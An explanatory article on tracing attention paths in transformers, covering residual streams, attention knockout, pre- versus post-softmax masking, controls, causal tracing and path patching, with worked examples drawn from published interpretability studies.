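# Tracing attention paths: how transformers combine scattered input into one representation

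## How does information pass between tokens in a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of small units, called tokens, and passes information between them using an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use a version of it. Tracing an attention path means finding out which of these transfers a model depends on when it gives a particular answer. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks.

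A capable model continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The wording comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 and which also tests whether the model reasons with the unstated animal. The prompt never says "spider", and each word holds only part of what the model needs. The word "animal" leaves thousands of candidates, "spins" could describe a wheel, and "webs" alone could mean several things. Somewhere inside the network, the model has to combine the information from these words and then recall a fact about the animal they describe.

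### Positions and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The splits can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space precedes it and two ("R" and "alph") when none does. For simplicity, we treat each of the eleven words in the spider prompt as one token. A token's position is its place in the input.

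The model keeps one vector, or list of numbers, for each position and updates it at every layer. The vector had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in a large model. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. At the start it encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector, and that result stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In the spider prompt the last position is "is", so information about spiders and legs must be in that position's vector after the final layer to affect the prediction.

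A layer has two parts, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call the feed-forward network. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the MLP adds this to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) = g(x_i W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices and $g$ is a non-linear function. The formula has only one position index because the model applies the same MLP to each position separately. The MLP at "webs" therefore has no access to the vector at "animal". This leaves attention as the only part of a layer that works across the sequence, as Irie (2025) points out in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*

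*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of the MLP as a memory, in which the columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ detect patterns and the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ supply the associated content. On that reading, an MLP is a natural place to store a fact such as a spider's leg count. But it can match a pattern only against what its own position already holds, so attention must first bring in the relevant information from other positions.

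Attention in these models is also restricted by a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Without the mask, a model in training could read the token it should predict. Even without an experiment, the mask rules out some positions as places where all three fragments could be combined. "Legs" comes before "animal", so the vector at "legs" contains nothing about the animal. "Animal" comes before "spins webs", so its vector cannot contain the spider. Only "webs" and "is" come late enough to hold all three fragments.

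### What an attention head moves

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, eight of them in the original transformer, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. At position $i$ that output is a weighted sum over source positions $j$:

$$\mathrm{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. The weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and add up to 1. To compute them, the head multiplies the vector at the receiving position by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$, and multiplies each source vector by another matrix to get a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight:

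$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues enforce the mask at this step, by setting the scores of forbidden positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

An attention head contains two separable mechanisms, and Elhage and colleagues build their whole analysis on this separation. Queries and keys determine which positions get a large weight, while the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what information the head moves from those positions. Suppose a head at "webs" puts nearly all its weight on "spins". With the same weight, it might be moving the meaning of the verb or only the information that the verb is in the present tense. The second possibility is plausible because, in slightly larger models than the ones they dissected,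 Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee that much information moves. The weights must add up to 1, so a head with no matching token still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) studies this pattern, known as the "attention sink". The value vector at such a token tends to be small, so the head adds little. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues prefer to plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the source token.

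An attention hop is a term $a_{i,j}\,x_j W_V W_O$ of the sum with $j < i$, which is the vector that a head moves from position $j$ to a later position $i$ in one layer. The term with $j = i$ is not a hop because it moves no information between positions. A path is a chain of hops, together with the processing between them, that leads from an input token to the output.

"Attention hop" describes what a family of analyses has in common, rather than naming one standard algorithm. Papers in the field use terms such as attention knockout, path patching or information flow instead. "Hop" also has other meanings. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), a hop is a reasoning step that uses the output of the previous step, for instance in a task where each number is how many places the model must jump back. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) discusses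 "multi-hop attention", a method for graph networks that lets attention reach beyond directly connected nodes. A hop in the reasoning sense might take several attention hops, or it might happen inside a single MLP and take none.

### Three routes through two layers

The smallest case in which routes become ambiguous has three tokens and two layers with one head each. Let the tokens be "animal", "spins" and "webs", at positions 1, 2 and 3, and ask how information from "animal" can get to "webs". It helps to leave out the MLPs, hold the attention weights fixed, and use a strict version of the mask that appears in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), under which a position attends only to earlier positions and the first attends to nothing. (The ordinary mask adds self-attention terms but no new sequence of crossings.)

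Write $a$ for the weights in layer 1 and $b$ for those in layer 2, and write $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the product $W_V W_O$ in each layer. After layer 1 the vectors are

$$x_2' = x_2 + a_{21}\,x_1 M_1, \qquad x_3' = x_3 + a_{31}\,x_1 M_1 + a_{32}\,x_2 M_1$$

and $x_1$ is unchanged. Layer 2 adds $b_{31}\,x_1 M_2 + b_{32}\,x_2' M_2$ to position 3. Substituting for $x_2'$ and collecting everything that contains $x_1$ leaves three terms.

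| Route from "animal" to "webs" | Term at position 3 | Weight in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Hop in layer 1, then stay | $a_{31}\,x_1 M_1$ | 0.1 |
| Stay, then hop in layer 2 | $b_{31}\,x_1 M_2$ | 0.1 |
| Hop to "spins" in layer 1, then to "webs" in layer 2 | $b_{32}\,a_{21}\,x_1 M_1 M_2$ | 0.9 |

Suppose that in both layers "webs" puts weight 0.1 on "animal" and 0.9 on "spins". Under the strict mask, "spins" can only attend to "animal", so $a_{21} = 1$. The route from "animal" to "webs" through "spins" therefore has a weight of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The row for "webs" in either attention map shows only 0.1 on "animal", so someone who reads just that row may conclude that the word hardly matters.

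Attention maps alone don't determine how much information each route carries, because the three terms also pass through different matrices. A head reads and writes only a small part of the residual stream, typically 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can use parts that do not overlap. If $M_2$ reads none of what $M_1$ wrote, the product $M_1 M_2$ is zero and the two-hop route carries no information, even though the attention maps are the same.

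Routes multiply quickly with depth. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, count them by noting that a signal can, at each layer, go through one of $H$ heads or skip the layer by way of the residual stream. The number of sequences that use exactly $l$ heads in a network of $L$ layers is

$$\binom{L}{l} H^l$$

With two layers of one head each, this gives two sequences of one head and one sequence of two, which are the three rows of the table. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the number of sequences of all lengths is $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, without counting the different choices of stopping places. If we instead count routes by their stopping places, with one head per layer, "animal" can reach "is" in the spider prompt by 5 routes in two layers, 1,365 in twelve, and about 3.8 million in 96, the depth of GPT-3.

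Most of these routes probably matter little. Dong and colleagues prove that attention layers stacked without residual connections or MLPs rapidly make the vectors at all positions identical, and they infer that real networks rely on routes through few heads. A token's position also matters. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) bounds the last position's sensitivity to any input token by a sum over all routes between them, each weighted by the attention along it. The derivation holds the attention weights fixed. Early tokens have many routes to the last position, while the last token has only the route that stays there. In the paper's tests, Gemini 1.5 was worse at copying a final 0 after a long run of ones than an initial 0 before one, and it was already failing on the final 0 at about 300 digits. This result fits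 the route count, though an upper bound only limits how much influence a token can have.

*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a second layer can greatly reduce the number of parameters a transformer needs for one task, finding the smallest value of $2(1 + x(s)\cdot x(t))$ over all pairs of tokens. With two layers, the first can find the best partner for each token, and the second can pick the smallest of the resulting values. This takes only one head per layer, and the number of parameters grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. A single layer needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-k}$ parameters, where $k$ rises linearly with the length of the input. The theorem applies to transformers without a causal mask, and it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

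A transformer can pass information through two attention heads in a row, but such a route may contribute almost nothing to its predictions. In an early study, Elhage and colleagues trained a small two-layer model without MLPs and found that these routes improved its predictions only slightly. They suspected that the routes matter more in larger models.

### What an attention map leaves open

A map of layer 2 shows which positions a head draws on, but by then a position can hold information from tokens other than its own. Yu and colleagues track this with an "information set" for each position, which starts with the position's own token and adds the set of each position it attends to. In the example, "spins" holds $\{1, 2\}$ after layer 1, so a hop from "spins" to "webs" can also deliver "animal".

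Irie uses the same fact to explain how a model can tell word order without any explicit marking of positions. In a one-layer model, the last position attends to the same three tokens whether the sequence is $(a, b, c)$ or $(b, a, c)$. In the second layer of a two-layer model, it attends to vectors that already include information from earlier tokens. These vectors draw on $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$ for the first sequence and $\{b\}$, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$ for the second, so the model can distinguish the two orders. MLPs between the layers make the vector at a position correspond even less closely to the token there, since the MLP at "spins" can turn the information that has arrived there into something that neither word expresses.

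A hop can also affect the answer without contributing any content to it. Elhage and colleagues found what they named induction heads in their two-layer model. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability of that token, which is how the model completes a name such as "Dursley" on its second appearance. Finding the right position requires information about which token came just before each earlier position. A head in layer 1 supplies this by moving each token's identity one position forward, where it becomes part of the key that the layer-2 head matches against. The pair works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on which words usually go together.

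The induction head's attention map shows only the second hop. The first hop, through the layer-1 head, changed where the induction head attended. The algebra of the three routes left out this effect because it held the attention weights fixed. If the layer-1 head's hops are blocked, the induction head loses the information it needs to find its target. The layer-1 head might still seem trivial from its own map, which shows it attending to the previous token.

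## How is an attention path cut, and how is the effect measured?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on a particular hop by blocking the hop, running the model again on the same prompt, and comparing the two outputs. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave this method, called attention knockout, its usual form in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They wanted to find the layers where information about a subject such as "Beats Music" reaches the end of the prompt "Beats Music is owned by". They took the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does.

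### The procedure

Suppose we want to test whether the answer "8" in the spider prompt depends on what "is" gets from "webs". The test has five steps:

1. Choose the source positions (here "webs") and the target positions that should no longer receive anything from them (here "is").
2. Choose the heads and layers. Geva and colleagues cut all heads in a run of neighbouring layers, known as a layer window.
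3. In those heads and layers, set the attention score of every chosen pair to minus infinity before the softmax, the formula that turns scores into weights.
4. Run the model on the same prompt, so that everything after the cut changes accordingly.
5. Compare the probability of the answer, or the accuracy over many prompts, with the uncut run.

The third step gives the chosen pairs zero weight, as the causal mask does for later positions. *ColdDDI* (2026), a study of how language models predict drug interactions, instead adds −10,000 to the scores, which in practice has the same effect.

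The cut removes a connection but leaves the token in place, so indirect routes stay open. If we block the hops from "animal" to "is", information about the animal can still reach "is" through "spins" or "webs".

Such indirect routes can matter much more than the direct one. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly when given one image but incorrectly when five irrelevant images were added. Blocking the hops from the irrelevant images straight to the last position, in layers 9 to 17 of 28, corrected only 3% of these answers. Blocking the hops from the same images to all text tokens corrected 47%. Most of the interference seems to pass into the words of the question first, so someone who tested only the direct hop would have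 concluded that the irrelevant images hardly mattered.

### Before or after the softmax

Blocking a source can also change the weights on the other sources, depending on whether the cut comes before or after the softmax. Suppose a head gives three sources the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and we block the first. If we set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, the two remaining weights are divided by their sum, 0.4, so the weights become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. If we instead set the first weight to zero after the softmax, they become 0, 0.3 and 0.1.

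Masking before the softmax therefore multiplies every surviving contribution by 2.5. Zeroing after the softmax leaves those contributions as they were, but the weights now add up to 0.4, a total that the head never produces on its own, and later layers may receive an unusually small output. (Setting the source's value vector to zero amounts to the same thing as zeroing its weight.)

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, work out how far each choice moves the head's output. Let $M$ be the total weight on the sources that remain, and let $\mu_{\text{cut}}$ and $\mu_{\text{kept}}$ be the weighted averages of the value vectors at the blocked and the remaining sources. The uncut output minus the cut output is

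$$e_{\text{zero}} = (1-M)\,\mu_{\text{cut}}, \qquad e_{\text{mask}} = (1-M)(\mu_{\text{cut}} - \mu_{\text{kept}})$$

Here $1 - M$ is 0.6. Zeroing compares the blocked source with nothing at all, while masking compares it with the average of the other sources. If we replace the value vectors by single numbers, the difference is easy to see:

| Value at the blocked source | Value at the other two | Uncut output | Masked before softmax | Zeroed after softmax |
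|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

When only the blocked source contributes to the output, the two methods give the same result. When all three sources hold the same content, masking changes nothing, while zeroing shrinks the output even though no distinct information is lost. In the last row, the blocked source resembles an attention sink, and zeroing it is harmless, but masking it more than doubles the output.

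This may help explain why Geva and colleagues found that blocking the last position from attending to the first token of the prompt usually lowered the answer's probability substantially, whatever that token was. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, but only by up to 40% when they left the first position open. They attributed this to a positional bias in GPT-like models and did not test its cause. Redistributed weight from an attention sink would produce this kind of effect, so it seems sensible to repeat any knockout that includes the first token with that token left unblocked.

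Some of the damage from zeroing attention weights comes from the lost total weight rather than from the missing tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the tokens with the highest weights at every head and layer of nine language models and counted how many they had to keep for the prediction loss to stay close to normal. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1, which is what masking before the softmax does, could substantially reduce that number. Geva and colleagues mask before the softmax, as do most of the later studies described here.

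### Measures of the effect

Geva and colleagues report the effect as the relative change in the probability of the model's answer, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 is an effect of −60%. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 for each of two models.

Other studies work with the logarithm of the probability. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which cuts hops from parts of a prompt describing grid puzzles, uses

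$$\Delta_{\%} = \frac{\bar{\ell}_m - \bar{\ell}_0}{|\bar{\ell}_0|} \times 100$$

where $\bar{\ell}_0$ is the average log-probability per answer token without the cut and $\bar{\ell}_m$ the average with it. A negative result means that the blocked part of the prompt supported the answer. A positive one means that it supplied a competing signal, so the model does better without it. The percentages are hard to compare between experiments. A fall in log-probability from −0.5 to −0.6 counts as −20%, and a fall from −5 to −5.1 counts as −2%, although in both cases the probability per token drops by about a tenth.

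Accuracy is easier to interpret, provided that the researcher counts both the answers a cut repairs and the answers it spoils. Huynh and colleagues also tried a cross-image mask, which stops image tokens from receiving anything from earlier tokens. It repaired 10% of the broken answers but spoiled 57% of those that had been right all along. The cut from irrelevant images to text spoiled only 5%. If the researchers had counted only repairs, the cross-image mask would look like a weak but real remedy, even though it mostly breaks the model.

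### Why researchers block several layers together

A cut in one layer often has little effect because the same information can cross in another. Geva and colleagues call this leakage. For example, if "is" has already received the relevant information from "webs" in layer 10, blocking the pair in layer 20 doesn't remove it. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, gives a similar reason for blocking windows of layers: information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream.

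There is no standard window size. Geva and colleagues used 9 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), which studies models that combine text with other kinds of input, uses three layers and reports similar results with other sizes. Geva and colleagues also compared windows of 1 to 21 layers. In GPT-2, blocking the words that express the relation ("is owned by") had no clear effect in any single layer but a large effect in wider windows. Wider windows generally did more damage, as expected, because they remove more of the model's connections.

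Researchers can find the layers where a transfer happens by moving the window through the network and repeating the test. A cut has little effect if it comes so early that the target can still get the information later, or so late that the information has already arrived. The effect therefore peaks at the layers where the model normally makes the transfer and cannot make up for it afterwards. In the study by Huynh and colleagues, blocking the hops from irrelevant images to text in layers 9 to 17 repaired 44–54% of broken answers, depending on the benchmark, compared with 8–33% in layers 0 to 8 and 5–13% in layers 18 to 27. The window's width limits the precision of the test, so this result can only place the interference somewhere in the middle third of the network.

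Windows deal with leakage between layers, but information can also leak through heads that aren't blocked. *ColdDDI* measures predictions with a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one group of drug interactions, blocking a single head from attending to the tokens that hold facts from a knowledge graph barely changed the score (+0.006). Blocking the three heads that attended to those tokens most lowered it by 0.019, and blocking all heads lowered it by 0.219. If blocking one head has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the transfer doesn't matter.

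### Controls

A fall in accuracy might mean only that the cut disrupted the model. To rule this out, researchers compare the fall with the effect of same-sized cuts elsewhere in the model.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this with random sets of edges. An edge is the connection between one source position and one target position in a layer. They fine-tuned a model to track the state of a small system through a series of moves. When they altered the model's internal record of the current state, the model usually computed the next state from the altered value. They looked for the edges that carried this value forward. In one version of the task, one edge in layer 22 accounted for 94% of the effect. In another, no single edge accounted for more than 24%, so they selected a set of four.

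Cutting those four edges together lowered the score for following the altered value by 0.532, from about 0.78. Among 1,000 random sets of four, drawn from 32 edges that had all looked plausible, cutting the median set lowered the score by 0.055, and 95% of the sets lowered it by no more than 0.254. When the original four edges were cut one at a time, the drops added up to 0.472, so testing edges individually would have understated their combined effect.

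If someone tests many edges and keeps the ones whose removal does the most damage, some of the measured effect will be due to chance. Testing the chosen edges on held-out data guards against this. Shih and colleagues chose their four edges using two samples of the data, then tested the same four on eight new samples. The average reduction on the new samples was 68.4%, almost the same as the 68.7% over all ten.

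Blocking a different source or target in the same heads is also a useful control. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) studies how models connect a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, with the person it belongs to in a multiple-choice question. It measures how strongly the presence of the matching person shifts the model away from the answer that treats both people alike. Blocking the hops from the item to the matching person, in two or three heads per model, reduced this shift by 9–23% across eight models. Blocking the hops from the item to the other person increased it by 5–6% in the four instruction-tuned models, so a control cut is not always neutral. Equally large random sets of heads from the same layers had an average effect close to zero, and none of 400 such sets matched the effect of the chosen heads.

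### A worked case: names against descriptions

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) combines most of these tools in a study of Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that picks one of several given options. An encoder has no causal mask, so every position can draw on positions before and after it. Each option in the input consists of a marker token followed by a name and a one-sentence description. The network produces one score at each marker and selects the option with the highest score.

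The description is supposed to state the rule. To test whether the model follows it, Khan and colleagues moved each name onto the next option's description. For a complaint about an invoice with the options "billing", "technical" and "other", the swap puts the name "billing" on the description of technical problems and "other" on the description that fits the complaint. A model that went by descriptions would now choose "other". On 951 such questions, the released version of Laya chose the option with the originally correct name 52.7% of the time, and a version the researchers had fine-tuned did so 58.8% of the time. They call this reliance on names the "name shortcut".

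To find where the names enter the decision, one experiment blocked the hops from each option's name to its own marker in a sample of 320 questions. The block covered all heads in a window of four layers, which was moved through the network's 28 layers. Blocking layers 14 to 17 of the fine-tuned model lowered the shortcut from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed, going from 90.3% to 90.0%.

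Khan and colleagues selected components on two types of question, about departments and topics, and tested them on two others, about hardware failures and sentiment. The fine-tuned model had seen all four types in training, so this is a check on the choice of components and not on how well the model generalises. The results on the held-out types were:

| Hops to the marker that were blocked | Layers | Name shortcut, held-out types | Accuracy with original names, all types |
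|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| From its own name | 12–15 | 65.0% | 90.6% |
| From its own name | 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| From its own name | 16–19 | 18.8% | 90.0% |
| From its own name | 18–21 | 57.5% | 90.3% |
| From its own name | all 28 | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| From its own description | 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| From the text | 14–17 | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| From the question | 14–17 | 75.0% | 90.9% |

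The two most effective windows share layers 16 and 17. In single-layer tests on the whole sample, cutting layer 16 lowered the shortcut rate by 41.2 points, but no layer had as large an effect as the full window. Cutting hops from the text, the question or the other options, or between names and descriptions, changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any window. A different kind of test pointed to about the same layers. Copying the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into a run with swapped names restored less than 5% of the lost margin before layer 13 and 70–90% of it at layer 16.

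Accuracy with the original names holds up after the cut because the name and description agree, so the marker can use the description. Testing only ordinary questions would therefore have made the transfer look irrelevant. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, the cut in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%, and a cut in all layers lowered it to 12.7%. Another version of Laya, trained with many of the names scrambled, followed the name on only 11.2% of the sample. Blocking the hops from the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised that figure to 55.9%. The training had left the transfer from the names in place but made the descriptions outweigh it.

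The researchers also looked for individual heads behind the shortcut by replacing the entire output of one head at a time with its average, instead of cutting edges. The largest effect among the 448 heads was 8.8 points, which is within the noise for only 80 questions. Replacing the ten most influential heads together lowered the held-out shortcut from 75.0% to 66.9%, compared with 73.6% for ten random heads. Replacing the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9% because those heads also have other functions, so this method was far less selective than cutting edges.

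Attention weights predicted the effect of the interventions fairly well across layers but not across heads. Khan and colleagues added up the weight that each marker puts on its own name and compared the total with the measured effect using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across 13 windows of layers the correlation was 0.73, though this is only suggestive because the windows overlap. Across heads it was 0.01. Two heads tied for the largest effect on the shortcut, but one put 71.8% of its weight on the name and the other 0.0%. The head with the highest weight on names, 74.8%, was not among the twenty most influential. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, since replacing a head's output removes everything the head does, not just its hops from names to markers.

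The researchers wrote down their predictions before the experiments, and nine of the twelve they could score were wrong. They expected the names to reach the markers early, so that a cut in layers 0 to 7 would lower the shortcut by at least 15 points, but the effect there was at most 0.6 points. They also expected ten heads to account for at least half of the summed effect of all heads, but found 29%. No outside party time-stamped the predictions, but with so many misses, it is unlikely that anyone improved them afterwards. The misses also suggest that knowing an architecture is a poor substitute for testing the whole network, since a test confined to the expected layers would have missed the effect.

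The study covers one architecture and four types of synthetic question. A language model wrote and labelled the texts, and the inputs average only 101 tokens, so information might follow other paths in longer and messier documents. As with any knockout, the cuts also put the network into states that did not occur in training. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of ablation might move the boundaries of the window by a layer or two.

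Within those limits, the cut shows that Laya's choice on the swapped questions needed something that moved from the name tokens to the markers in the middle layers. What moved is still unknown, because by layer 14 the vectors at the name tokens can hold much more than the name. Accuracy with the original names was still 90.3% after every direct hop from the text to the markers was blocked, so information about the text probably reaches the markers through other tokens, and the name tokens are an obvious candidate. The hop might carry only the identity of the word "billing", or it might equally carry the result of a comparison between "billing" and the complaint about the invoice that was completed at the name token. Blocking the hop would lower the shortcut in either case.

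## How can one test what a path carries?

Blocking a hop doesn't show what it carries, so researchers also leave the connection in place and change what passes through it. In activation patching, they record an internal vector while the model runs on one prompt, then insert it at the same place in a run on another.

For the spider prompt, the second prompt could be "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", which a capable model should continue with "6". We call the run on the original prompt the clean run and the run on the altered prompt the corrupted run. The prompts differ in only two words, so a patch doesn't change what they share, such as the fact that the question is about legs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of prompts determines what a patch can detect. To study "The Colosseum is in", one can patch from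 "The Louvre is in" to find the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence to find the parts that represent its language.

The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged input, uses patching only for replaced and misspelled words, because the other kinds of damage it tests change the number of tokens.

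### Restoring an answer and breaking it

A patch can go in either direction. Copying a clean vector into the corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying a corrupted vector into the clean run tests whether the original vector is necessary for that answer. Many papers call the first "denoising" and the second "noising", even when neither run contains noise.

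A common measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, before it converts scores into probabilities. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, expresses the effect of a restoring patch as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

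Suppose the score for "8" minus the score for "6" is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. We then restore the clean vector at "webs" in one layer, and the difference rises to 2.0:

$$R = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

The patch closes 75% of the gap. Restoring the same position one layer later might also close 75%, because much of the same information is still there. The scores of different patches can therefore add up to more than 100%, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that the vector holds 75% of the relevant information.

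The two directions often pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

| How C depends on A and B | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| C needs only one of them | Restores the answer | No effect |

In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Prize", because the second word is still wrong. Restoring the neuron does, even though both of its inputs are corrupted. A successful restoration therefore shows that the rest of the model can produce the answer from that point, but it doesn't show how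 the information got there.

This limitation is greatest near the end of a network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the test to Mamba-130M, a language model without attention. On a task about odd and even counts, restoring one vector at the position where the answer is read, with one block left in the network, recovered 97.5% of the gap even though all other positions still held corrupted vectors. Almost any model would show a high recovery there because so little computation remains.

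### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. It is the best-known early use of restoration in language models. They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the input vectors of the subject, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's input vectors. They then restored one clean vector at a time, at each position and layer, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", recovered.

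On 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. This effect was a new finding. Restoring the vector at the prompt's last position in late layers also had a large effect, as expected. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

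Meng and colleagues then restored the vector at the subject's last token while holding the later MLPs at that position at their corrupted outputs, so that its effect could not pass through them. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had hardly any effect, while restoring those in higher layers still worked. Freezing the attention layers in the same way produced no such contrast. They concluded that the middle-layer MLPs turn a representation of the subject into facts about it, which attention later moves to the last position. This experiment gave more direct evidence of the MLPs' role than the grid of single restorations alone.

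Noise is convenient because it requires no second prompt, but it damages everything the subject's vectors represent. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) compared noise with a matched prompt on text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", where GPT-2 usually continues with another number. Running one head on noisy input lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, while running it on a prompt with a different number left the probability at 88.0%. This suggests that the head helps the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen, and has little to do with which number it was.

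Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers no longer used noise much, partly because results depend heavily on its strength. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, applying causal tracing to models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. It finds the same early and late sites in all four models it covers.

### Patching a single hop

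If we patch a head's output, the change reaches every later component that reads it. The head might affect the answer directly, or only by changing what another head does. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only one chosen receiver.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their corrupted prompts had the same structure but used three unrelated names. To test the route from a sender head to a receiver, they followed five steps:

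1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the corrupted run and freezing all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run. With the other heads frozen, the sender's change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only this input to the receiver, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.
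5. Compare the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" with its original value, which averages 3.56.

Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. They took the final vector at the last position as the receiver and found that patching any of three late-layer heads caused a large drop. These heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, put an average of 59% of their attention weight on the name that the model should output. To check what the heads move, the researchers multiplied the vectors at name tokens by each head's value and output matrices and read the result as scores for words. The name was among the top five words in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

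When the researchers removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. This is the case in the second row of the table above, where corrupting one component has little effect because another can do the same job.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

One hop contributes $a\,v$ to the receiving position, where $a$ is the attention weight and $v = x_j W_V W_O$ is the content moved from the source. If a patch changes these to $a'$ and $v'$, the change in the contribution is

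$$a'v' - av = (a'-a)\,v + a\,(v'-v) + (a'-a)(v'-v)$$

The first term is the effect of changing how much the head draws on the source, and the second is the effect of moving different content with the same weight. The third appears only when both the weight and the content change. Patching only a head's queries or keys isolates the first term, and patching only its values isolates the second.

Wang and colleagues used this separation to explain how the Name Mover Heads pick "Mary" over "John". They applied path patching with the queries of these heads as the receiver and found four heads in the middle layers that influence those queries. Patching the four heads made the Name Mover Heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for the subject, John). These heads affect the answer by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend.

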